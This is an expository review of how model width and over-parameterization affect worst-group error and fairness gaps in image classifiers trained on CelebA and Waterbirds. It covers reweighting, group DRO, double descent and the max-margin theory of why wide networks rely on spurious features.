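# Over-parameterization, model width and group fairness in image classifiers

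## Groups, error gaps, model width and the two image datasets

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to classify hair colour in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. It labelled 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those in the category where it was least accurate. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that this category is blond men in networks large enough to fit all their training photographs. Accuracy is far higher for blond women. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference to how few blond men CelebA contains. Only about 15% of the people in it are blond, and only 6% of those are men.

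A network is over-parameterized when it has enough parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to fit every one of its training examples. Most image classifiers in ordinary use are over-parameterized for datasets of this size, because making a network larger usually lowers its average error. But some researchers have found that larger networks make more mistakes on small groups such as the blond men, while others have found no such harm. Researchers also disagree about whether the usual remedy, adding a penalty for unequal error rates to the training objective, has any effect once a network can fit its training data perfectly.

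### Groups, core features and spurious features

In this research, a group is a set of examples that share both a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, written $g = (y, a)$. CelebA has two hair labels and two genders, so it has four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. "Men" is not a group, because it includes examples with both labels.

The label depends on a core feature, which here is hair color. A spurious feature only tends to occur with the label in the training data. In CelebA's training photographs, about 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women. A beard or a heavy jaw is therefore evidence against "blond" in this dataset, although neither rules out blond hair. A network that uses this evidence will usually be right, but it will be wrong about blond men.

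### Waterbirds and CelebA

CelebA has 202,599 photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. The experiments use the annotation for blond hair as the label and the one for being male as the attribute. CelebA's official split has a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final measurement, and all three have the same skew.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for their 2019 paper by cutting birds out of photographs from one existing collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. Water backgrounds show an ocean or lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

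*Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on a training method for small groups, tabulates the size of every group in both datasets.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| | All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
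| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| | All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

These counts hold up. The columns add up to the totals that Veldanda and colleagues give for each split, and the smallest training groups, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,387 blond men, match the figures in the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues. (The running text of *Mind the GAP* attaches the Waterbirds percentages to the wrong groups. The 73% majority is landbirds on land, not waterbirds on water.)

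In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, unlike in the training set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, because a skewed test set would have held too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group. Researchers who report an average accuracy on Waterbirds therefore first weight the groups back to their training proportions, so waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that average. The balance also gives anyone who tunes a network on the validation set far better information about the rare groups than a practitioner would normally have, as Sagawa and colleagues themselves stress.

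The spurious feature also predicts the label more accurately in Waterbirds than in CelebA. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. On CelebA, a classifier that used only gender would reach 85%, the same as one that always predicted "not blond", because most women in the collection are not blond either. Gender in CelebA still shifts the odds, mainly in one direction.

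The "groups" in Waterbirds are also backgrounds, not people. Veldanda and colleagues treat the background as the sensitive attribute, as a fairness study would treat gender or race, but mistaking a gull in a bamboo forest for a landbird is not unfair to anyone. The dataset is a controlled test of whether a network relies on a spurious feature, and its results apply to fairness to people only by analogy.

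Both datasets remain standard benchmarks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses them and also reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

### Worst-group error and the gap between groups

The simplest way to see how a classifier does on small groups is to compute its error rate in each group and keep the highest. That is the worst-group error. For a model $w$ whose prediction is $\hat{Y}$,

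$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\ \Pr[\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid g].$$

Fairness research more often compares two groups with each other. Take "blond" as the positive label. A false negative is then a blond person whom the classifier labels "not blond", and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of blond people it misses in this way. The FNR gap is the difference between the rates for the two values of the attribute:

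$$\mathrm{FNR}_a = \Pr[\hat{Y} = 0 \mid Y = 1, A = a], \qquad \text{FNR gap} = \left|\mathrm{FNR}_0 - \mathrm{FNR}_1\right|.$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that this gap should be zero, and called the criterion equal opportunity. Their example is lending, where people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. They offered it as a replacement for an older criterion, demographic parity, under which both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate whatever their true labels:

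$$\Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0] = \Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1].$$

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched, and might well do so if it had little data on one of the groups. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in how often the positive label occurs. In CelebA's test set, 20% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a perfect classifier of blond hair would satisfy equal opportunity exactly but violate demographic parity by 18 percentage points.

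Equal opportunity has its own weakness, which is that a network can satisfy it by doing worse on one group. Suppose a network misses 10% of blond women and 50% of blond men, and has an error rate below 50% on everyone else. Its FNR gap is 40 points and its worst-group error is 50%. Raising the threshold for labeling a woman blond until the network also misses 50% of blond women would close the gap but leave the worst-group error at 50%.

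| | Blond women missed | Blond men missed | FNR gap | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 50% |
| After | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The change would close the gap by mislabelling 992 more blond women in the CelebA test set, without correcting any errors for blond men or anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and documents it in the how-to examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In those examples, parity came partly from better performance for women and partly from worse performance for men.

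In the extreme case, a classifier never predicts "blond". It misses every blond woman and every blond man, so its FNR gap is zero and its worst-group error is 100%, yet it is still right on 87% of the CelebA test set. The gap can also widen while worst-group error falls. If a network goes from missing half of each group to missing 10% of blond women and 40% of blond men, the gap grows from 0 to 30 points even though both groups are better off.

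Worst-group error covers all four groups, while the FNR gap covers only the two with a positive label. Veldanda and colleagues treat "waterbird" as the positive label when they compute the gap on Waterbirds, so the gap excludes landbirds on water, the second-rarest group in training.

To compare networks that differ in both accuracy and gap, they use a third quantity, fairness-constrained test error. A classifier of this kind produces a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. They pick a separate threshold for each value of the attribute to minimize error while keeping the FNR gap under a stated limit, then report the resulting test error. Neither high accuracy nor a small gap is enough on its own for a network to do well on this measure.

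### Ordinary training and its alternatives

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the prediction for an example moves away from its label. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

This objective weights each group in proportion to its size. A network that misclassified every blond man in the CelebA training set and no one else would have a training error of 0.9%.

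Reweighting is the standard remedy. It divides each example's loss by $\hat{p}_g$, the share of the training set that belongs to the example's group:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{rw}}(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\, \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Since $\hat{p}_g$ is $n_g/n$, the group sizes cancel, leaving the sum of the groups' average losses, so every group has equal weight. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and on CelebA, one blond man counts as much as 52 women who are not blond. The method requires the group of each training example, but not the group of a new photograph.

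Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images. A fairness penalty instead keeps all the data and adds a term to the loss that grows with the difference between groups. For this penalty, Veldanda and colleagues use MinDiff, which comes with Google's TensorFlow software and penalizes differences between the scores that two groups receive.

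### Width, the interpolation threshold and double descent

Width is the number of channels or features in each layer of a network. In an image network, each channel is a filtered version of the picture that might respond to edges at a certain angle or to a certain texture. Researchers like to vary width because it changes a network's size smoothly without changing its design. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because each layer's weights connect every incoming channel to every outgoing one.

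Training error falls as width grows, and the interpolation threshold is the width at which it first reaches zero. A model is under-parameterized below this threshold and over-parameterized above it.

Statistics textbooks used to advise stopping well short of that point. Test error was expected to follow a U-shaped curve as models grew, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise in its training set. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that the U is only the first part of the curve. They fitted models with more and more random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, one for each training example, and then fell again, below its earlier minimum. They named this shape double descent.

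They explain this by the number of coefficient settings that fit the training data. At the threshold there is effectively only one, and its curve has to bend sharply to pass through every point. Beyond the threshold there are many, and the training procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be the smoothest. Adding features gives it more settings to choose from. In a toy example with ten data points, the size of the fitted coefficients (suitably scaled) dropped from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

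*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the same shape in modern networks, including the ResNets used throughout the fairness experiments. (A ResNet is an image network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer; the number after the name is the number of layers.) The peak was most marked when some training labels were wrong, and it sometimes flattened into a plateau with clean labels.

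They also showed that the threshold is not a matter of parameter count alone. For a training procedure $T$, meaning the network together with the way it learns, they define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that $T$ can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T) = \max\{\, n : \text{the mean training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples is at most } \varepsilon \,\}.$$

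The threshold lies where this number equals the size of the training set. More training examples move it towards larger networks, as do wrong labels and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which make the data harder to fit. Longer training moves it towards smaller networks, so the same network can pass from under- to over-parameterized during training. Whether a network is over-parameterized therefore depends on the dataset and the training run as well as the network itself. A wide network may not be over-parameterized if its training stops early.

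Double descent has since come to seem somewhat less strange. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that physicists studying learning had described it decades earlier, and that linear models show it too. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions its practical relevance, because the peak is not expected under common practices such as early stopping and generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers. The peak matters little for the fairness experiments, which draw on the second descent, the finding that test error keeps falling as a network grows past the threshold. This finding concerns average error, which can fall while the error rate for blond men rises, because they make up only 0.9% of the cases.

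### Two ways of varying width

On CelebA, researchers train whole ResNets of different widths. They follow Nakkiran and colleagues, whose networks have $k$ channels in the first block of layers and $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ in the later ones. The standard ResNet-18 has $k = 64$. The 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues varies $k$ from 1 to 96 in a ResNet-10, and Veldanda and colleagues vary it from 1 to 64 in a variant of ResNet-18.

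On Waterbirds both teams use a random-feature model instead. They take a ResNet-18 that has already learned from ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, freeze it, and pass each bird picture through it to obtain a list of numbers $x$. They then multiply $x$ by a random matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and set any negative results to zero:

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) \in \mathbb{R}^m.$$

A logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, learns to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds using $\phi(x)$. Only this classifier is trained; the ResNet stays frozen and $W$ keeps its random values. The model's width is $m$, the number of random features, which goes up to 10,000.

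"Wider" therefore means different things on the two datasets. In a CelebA ResNet, extra channels change which facial features the network can learn to detect. In the Waterbirds model, the frozen ResNet fixes the information available about the image, and extra width only adds more random features computed from it. The Waterbirds set-up takes little compute and is close to the models that theorists can analyse, but it differs from how anyone would build a bird classifier in practice.

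The thresholds are also in different units. Veldanda and colleagues place them at a width of 11 channels for CelebA and 400 random features for Waterbirds. The CelebA threshold is well below the standard width of 64, so an off-the-shelf ResNet-18 is well into the over-parameterized range on 162,770 photographs, at least after the 48,000 training steps they used. The Waterbirds threshold is less than a tenth of the number of training images, whereas Belkin and colleagues found their peak at one feature per image. This is likely because the models in Belkin and colleagues' experiment had to reproduce a target value exactly for every digit, while a bird classifier makes no training error once each bird is on the right side of a dividing line. Features from a network already trained on ImageNet probably separate many of the birds before the classifier is trained.

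## The case that larger models hurt minority groups

The claim that a larger network can be worse for small groups dates from May 2020. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers of many widths, all with reweighting, and compared their errors on each group. Average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error was lowest in models too small to fit their training data and far higher in models that fit it perfectly. If this holds generally, choosing a network's size by its average accuracy, as is usual, will tend to favor networks that do badly on small groups such as the blond men in CelebA.

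### Training for the worst group

The 2020 study followed a disappointing result from the year before. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues tried to lower worst-group error directly, by replacing the average loss of ordinary training with the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_w \; \max_g \; \hat{R}_g(w), \qquad \hat{R}_g(w) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

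This is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. Whenever it draws an example from a group, it raises that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. The network therefore learns most from the groups it is currently getting wrong. Reweighting is cruder because it fixes the weights in advance from the group sizes, whether or not the small groups turn out to be hard.

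They compared group DRO with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a language model is given pairs of sentences and has to judge whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. The spurious feature is words like "never", which appear unusually often in the contradictions. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
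|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |

The new objective, group DRO, made no difference on CelebA. Every network in the table correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in its worst group, and a network with almost no loss on any training example is already close to optimal for both objectives. But what the networks learned from the blond men in the training set did not generalize to new ones.

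This argument is a little too strong for Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, but group DRO did 17 points better on that dataset, even though both networks fit every training image. Many networks can fit the same images perfectly, and the objective can apparently still influence which one training produces.

Average accuracy gives little sign of any of this. In the slides for their July 2020 conference talk, Sagawa and colleagues break down the errors of a Waterbirds network with an average error of 3%. It misclassifies 0.4% of landbirds on land, 5% of waterbirds on water, 21% of landbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land. The network is relying on the background, since it does much worse on both kinds of bird when the background is unusual, but those two groups make up only 5% of the average.

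Group DRO worked much better once strong regularization stopped the networks from fitting their training data perfectly. This raised the question of whether a network too small to fit its training data would also perform better on the rare groups.

### Worst-group error at different widths

Sagawa and colleagues' narrowest CelebA network, with width 1, has eight channels in its last block of layers, so it predicts hair colour from only eight numbers. Their widest, with width 96, has several thousand times as many parameters. Their Waterbirds models used between 1 and 10,000 random features.

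They used reweighting throughout. Without it, a small model has little reason to learn about the rare groups at all.

They trained the CelebA networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), with only a light penalty on large parameters and no data augmentation, and averaged the error over the last ten epochs. The results therefore describe networks after long training, with little to stop the wide ones from fitting their training data.

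| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, over-parameterized | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, best over-parameterized model | 0% | 42.4% |

The width-1 network misclassified at most 46 of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, while the over-parameterized networks misclassified more than 108. An error rate measured on 180 photographs is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, far less than the difference of at least 34 points here. The difference on Waterbirds is smaller, at 16 points, but every group in that test set has at least 642 images, so chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain either difference.

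The small models did worse than the wide ones on the training data but better on new data. At width 1, worst-group error was 13 points higher on the test set than on the training set. In the over-parameterized CelebA networks, it rose from zero to more than 60%. The wide networks had learned the right answer for every blond man in the training set, but this did not carry over to most of the blond men they had not seen.

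Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorization, and prove a version of the explanation for linear classifiers. A wide network can use the spurious feature for most of the data and memorize the few examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. A small network lacks the capacity to memorize them, and reweighting heavily penalizes errors on them, so it has to learn something about hair.

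Average test error fell as the networks grew on both datasets, even though the larger networks did worse on the smallest group. A developer who measured only average error would therefore see no reason to use a smaller network. Only someone who had labelled the groups and checked each one separately would find the problem.

### The simulation

Real photographs do not allow a researcher to change one property of the data and hold the others fixed. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset in which they could. It has 3,000 training points, each with a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, both of which are either $+1$ or $-1$. The two agree for 90% of the points, which form the majority, and disagree for the other 300. The input has two parts, a core feature centred on the label and a spurious feature centred on the attribute:

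$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and the variances are $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} = 100$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}} = 1$, so the core feature is much noisier. Each of its coordinates matches the sign of the label only 54% of the time, while each coordinate of the spurious feature matches the sign of the attribute 84% of the time. A model therefore has to combine many coordinates of the core feature to infer the label, but it needs only a few coordinates of the spurious feature to infer the attribute, which matches the label for 90% of points.

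They then fitted reweighted random-feature models of increasing width, as on Waterbirds. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, but in the over-parameterized range the error levelled off near 55%, which is worse than random guessing. The over-parameterized CelebA networks also did worse than random guessing on blond men. Reproducing the effect in data unrelated to faces or birds makes it harder to attribute to some quirk of the photographs.

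Extra width no longer hurt the worst group when they removed the spurious signal from the data, or when they balanced the groups so that label and attribute agreed only half the time. Width hurt more when they made the spurious feature more informative relative to the core feature. They measure this with the ratio $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} / \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$, which they call the spurious-to-core information ratio and set to 100 in the main simulation. Average error improved with width in every setting they tried, including those in which the minority suffered most.

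This is good evidence that the harm depends on the data and that width does not harm small groups in general. It is weaker evidence about which property of the data matters. The majority's share determines both how rare the minority is and how well the attribute predicts the label, so balancing the groups changes both at once and the balanced runs cannot separate their effects. Removing the spurious signal keeps the 300 minority points, but a model can then no longer distinguish them from the majority. A real group can be both rare and hard to classify for reasons unrelated to a spurious feature, such as poorer photographs, but the simulation includes no such group.

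### What the small CelebA network gives up

The small network treats the groups more evenly, but its average error is high. On CelebA it is 11.3%, barely better than the 13.3% of a classifier that labels every photograph "not blond". A width-96 network that the same researchers trained without reweighting had an average error of 4.6%, which means over 1,300 fewer mistakes on the 19,962 test photographs. The small network correctly classifies about 60 more blond men than the wide reweighted networks do.

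Some of this is by design, because reweighting gives the large groups less influence on training, and a model limited to eight numbers has to give up accuracy on those groups to improve on the small ones. The comparison with always answering "not blond" also makes the small network look a little worse than it is, because that classifier is wrong about every blond person in the collection. Even so, I doubt that many developers would accept the tradeoff, and a network that misclassifies a quarter of any group is not a good one. The experiment is much more useful as evidence about the effects of width than as a reason to use very small networks.

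### Whether width does harm or cancels reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues reweighted every model in these comparisons, but later writers sometimes omit this condition when they cite the result. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, summarize it as harm from model size without mentioning the reweighting, then discuss later experiments in which larger models did no worse on the worst group. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, limit the finding to reweighted training and describe the effect of over-parameterization under ordinary training as less understood.

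The condition matters because the same numbers could have two explanations. Extra width might make a network perform worse on small groups. Or it might only cancel the benefit of reweighting, so that a wide network does about as badly on those groups as it would have without reweighting.

The CelebA results look more like a loss of the benefit of reweighting. The over-parameterized networks, trained with reweighting, misclassified over 60% of blond men. The 2019 network, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, misclassified 58.9% of its worst group. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design, but it suggests that reweighting had almost no effect in the wide networks. The reason would be the same one that made group DRO fail on CelebA: even a large weight has little effect on a loss that is already close to zero.

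Later work on reweighting supports this reading. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, take the 2020 paper to have found that larger models respond less to reweighting than smaller ones, and they work out how the response fades in a simple case. They retrain only the last layer of a network, to separate a rare class from a common one. Let $\pi$ be the rare class's share of the data and $\delta$ the number of inputs to that layer divided by the number of examples. For Gaussian data and a squared loss, the weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

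$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}, \qquad \delta < 2\pi.$$

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, and the second corrects for the size of the model. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4. That is right for a very small model, but a layer with one input for every five examples needs a weight of 7. With two or more inputs for every five examples, no weight is large enough to equalize the errors. Both thresholds are well below one input per example, so reweighting can begin to fail before a model is over-parameterized. The theory covers two classes and a linear layer, not four groups and a whole ResNet, but it gives a reason to expect reweighting to lose its effect gradually rather than suddenly at the interpolation threshold.

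The length of training also matters. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, argue that reweighting helps an over-parameterized network learn rare classes sooner but does not change the solution it eventually reaches. The 2020 measurements on CelebA come from the last ten of 50 epochs, when most of that early benefit would have disappeared.

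## Why a model that can memorize may rely on the wrong feature

Many parameter settings give a network zero training error, and some of them would also classify new blond men correctly, by using the hair itself. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues try to explain why training tends to end at a setting that would not. They argue that, among the solutions that fit the data, training converges to the one with the smallest parameters. Every memorized example makes the parameters larger, so this solution uses whichever feature leaves the fewest examples to memorize, and that can be the spurious one. Their analysis of a linear model also explains why reweighting loses its effect and suggests changes to the loss that restore it.

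### What it costs to memorize an example

The label $y$ and the attribute $a$ work as in their simulation. The core and spurious features are now single numbers, and Sagawa and colleagues add $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\right).$$

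The noise features contain no information about the label or the attribute. They represent the incidental details that make each photograph unique, and $N$ represents model width.

When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. A linear model can therefore memorize an example, which here means adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to the model's weights. This changes the model's output on that example and hardly affects its output on any other, including new ones.

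The margin of an example is $y(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when the model $w$ classifies the example correctly. Of all the models that give every training example a margin of at least 1, training selects the one with the smallest norm:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

Rescaled to length one, this is the max-margin classifier, the one whose dividing line stays as far as possible from the nearest training example.

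Suppose the core and spurious features leave an example short of the required margin by $m$. Its noise vector has a squared length of about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, so the model has to add $m/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ times that vector to its weights. This raises $\|w\|^2$ by $m^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Because the noise vectors are perpendicular, the increases for different examples add up.

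Suppose a training set has 1,000 points, 50 of them in the minority, with $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ and almost no noise in the spurious feature. The core feature has the wrong sign when noise shifts it by more than 1 toward the opposite label, which happens with probability 0.159. A model that relied on the core feature would therefore have to memorize at least about 159 points, while one that relied on the spurious feature would have to memorize only the 50 minority points. If 300 of the 1,000 points were in the minority, relying on the core feature would require less memorization.

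| Minority points out of 1,000 | To memorize if the model uses the core feature | To memorize if it uses the spurious feature | Fewer with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 159 | 50 | Spurious feature |
| 300 | about 159 | 300 | Core feature |

By this count, the model switches to the wrong feature at a majority share of about 84%. The count ignores constants. It also leaves out that points barely on the right side need some help from the noise features, that points far on the wrong side need more help than others, and that a model can combine the two features instead of choosing one.

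Even so, the count agrees fairly well with the simulation. Each feature there had 100 coordinates, and averaging them reduces the variance of the core noise from 100 to 1, as in the example. Relying on the core feature would leave about 476 of the 3,000 points to memorize, against 300 for the spurious feature, and large models did use the spurious feature. With balanced groups, the spurious feature would leave 1,500, and greater width no longer hurt performance. If the spurious feature becomes noisier while the minority stays at 300, then by this count models should switch to the core feature at an information ratio of about 2. Sagawa and colleagues found that small models outperformed large ones only at ratios of 1 or more.

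The count also shows why average error can improve at the same time. In the simulation, predictions from the spurious feature alone are wrong for 10% of points, compared with 16% for the core feature alone, so relying on the spurious feature gives a lower average error. Bombari and Mondelli prove a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss if the test data contain the same correlation as the training data.

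### The theorem and its proof

Two propositions turn the count into bounds on the norm. Both hold for large enough $N$, with high probability, and under the noise conditions of the theorem below. Proposition 1 covers models that ignore the core feature. At least one of them fits all the training data with

$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority points and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. Sagawa and colleagues build this model explicitly. It gives the spurious feature a weight of about 1.3, which is enough for a margin of 1 on every majority point. The same weight pushes minority points to a margin as low as about $-1.6$, so the noise features have to make up about 2.6 for each of them.

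Proposition 2 covers models that ignore the spurious feature. If there are at least 100 minority points, every such model that fits the data has

$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $n$ counts all the training points and $\gamma_3$ is another constant. When the minority is a small enough part of the data, the first model has the smaller norm.

Theorem 1 extends this to models that use both features. Let $p_{\text{maj}}$ be the majority's share and $n_{\text{maj}}$ its size, and suppose that

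$$p_{\text{maj}} \ge 1 - \tfrac{1}{2001}, \quad n_{\min} \ge 100, \quad \sigma^2_{\text{core}} \ge 1, \quad \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} \le \frac{1}{16 \log(100\, n_{\text{maj}})}, \quad \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} \le \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}.$$

Then for every $N$ above some $N_0$, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. The second half of the theorem is about a model with no noise features, trained with reweighting on unlimited data. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 when $p_{\text{maj}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2001}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}} = 0$.

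The proof of the first half begins with the model from Proposition 1. The max-margin solution cannot have a larger norm than that model, and memorizing is expensive, so it can memorize at most 0.5% of the majority points. But a model that memorizes so few of them cannot be relying on the noisy core feature. If $\delta$ is the share of majority points that the solution memorizes and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then, leaving out some small terms,

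$$\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Err}_{\text{wg}}) \ge -\frac{2}{\sigma_{\text{core}}}.$$

With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, a model that memorizes 16% of the majority could have a worst-group error as low as 16%, which is what the core feature alone achieves. If the model memorizes 5%, the error is at least 36%. If it memorizes 0.5%, the error is about 72%, or 67% when the small terms are included.

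The second half of the proof considers a model without noise features. This model cannot memorize, so relying on the spurious feature would cause errors on the minority points, which reweighting penalizes heavily. With unlimited data, the best weights are $2/\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ on the core feature and zero on the spurious one.

That result depends entirely on reweighting. Under ordinary training, the same small model would learn a weight of 2 on the core feature and $\ln 2000 \approx 7.6$ on the spurious one, and would misclassify more than 99% of the minority. The theorem therefore shows that reweighting works in the small model but not in the very large one, rather than that a small model is safer in itself.

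### Why reweighting stops mattering

The theorem can treat reweighted and ordinary training alike in the large model because both end at the same classifier. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a linear model trained by gradient descent on data that it can separate perfectly. The usual classification loss never reaches zero, so the weights go on growing after the last training error has disappeared. After $t$ steps they are

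$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the minimum-norm solution defined above and $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly, if at all. The direction of $w(t)$ alone decides the predictions, and it approaches the max-margin direction.

This happens because the loss on an example with margin $m$ is close to $e^{-m}$ once $m$ is large. As all the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss and determine where the dividing line goes. Multiplying an example's loss by a weight $\omega$ has little effect on this, because

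$$\omega e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln \omega)}.$$

Weighting an example has the same effect as reducing its margin by a fixed amount. On Waterbirds, a weight of 62 for a waterbird on land is equivalent to reducing its margin by about 4.1. This reduction matters early in training but becomes negligible as the margins grow without limit.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue even more briefly in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and that copies of a point do not move the line that lies farthest from the nearest points. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) treat this formally and extend it to non-linear networks under assumptions about separability.

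The theory gives little indication of how soon this happens. In the linear model, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) is more informative about real networks. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early on, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to how many test images the network labelled as dogs. For a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks.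 A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

Two other results from Byrd and Lipton support the max-margin explanation. A penalty on large parameters, which stops the margins from growing indefinitely, restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalize large parameters, did not.

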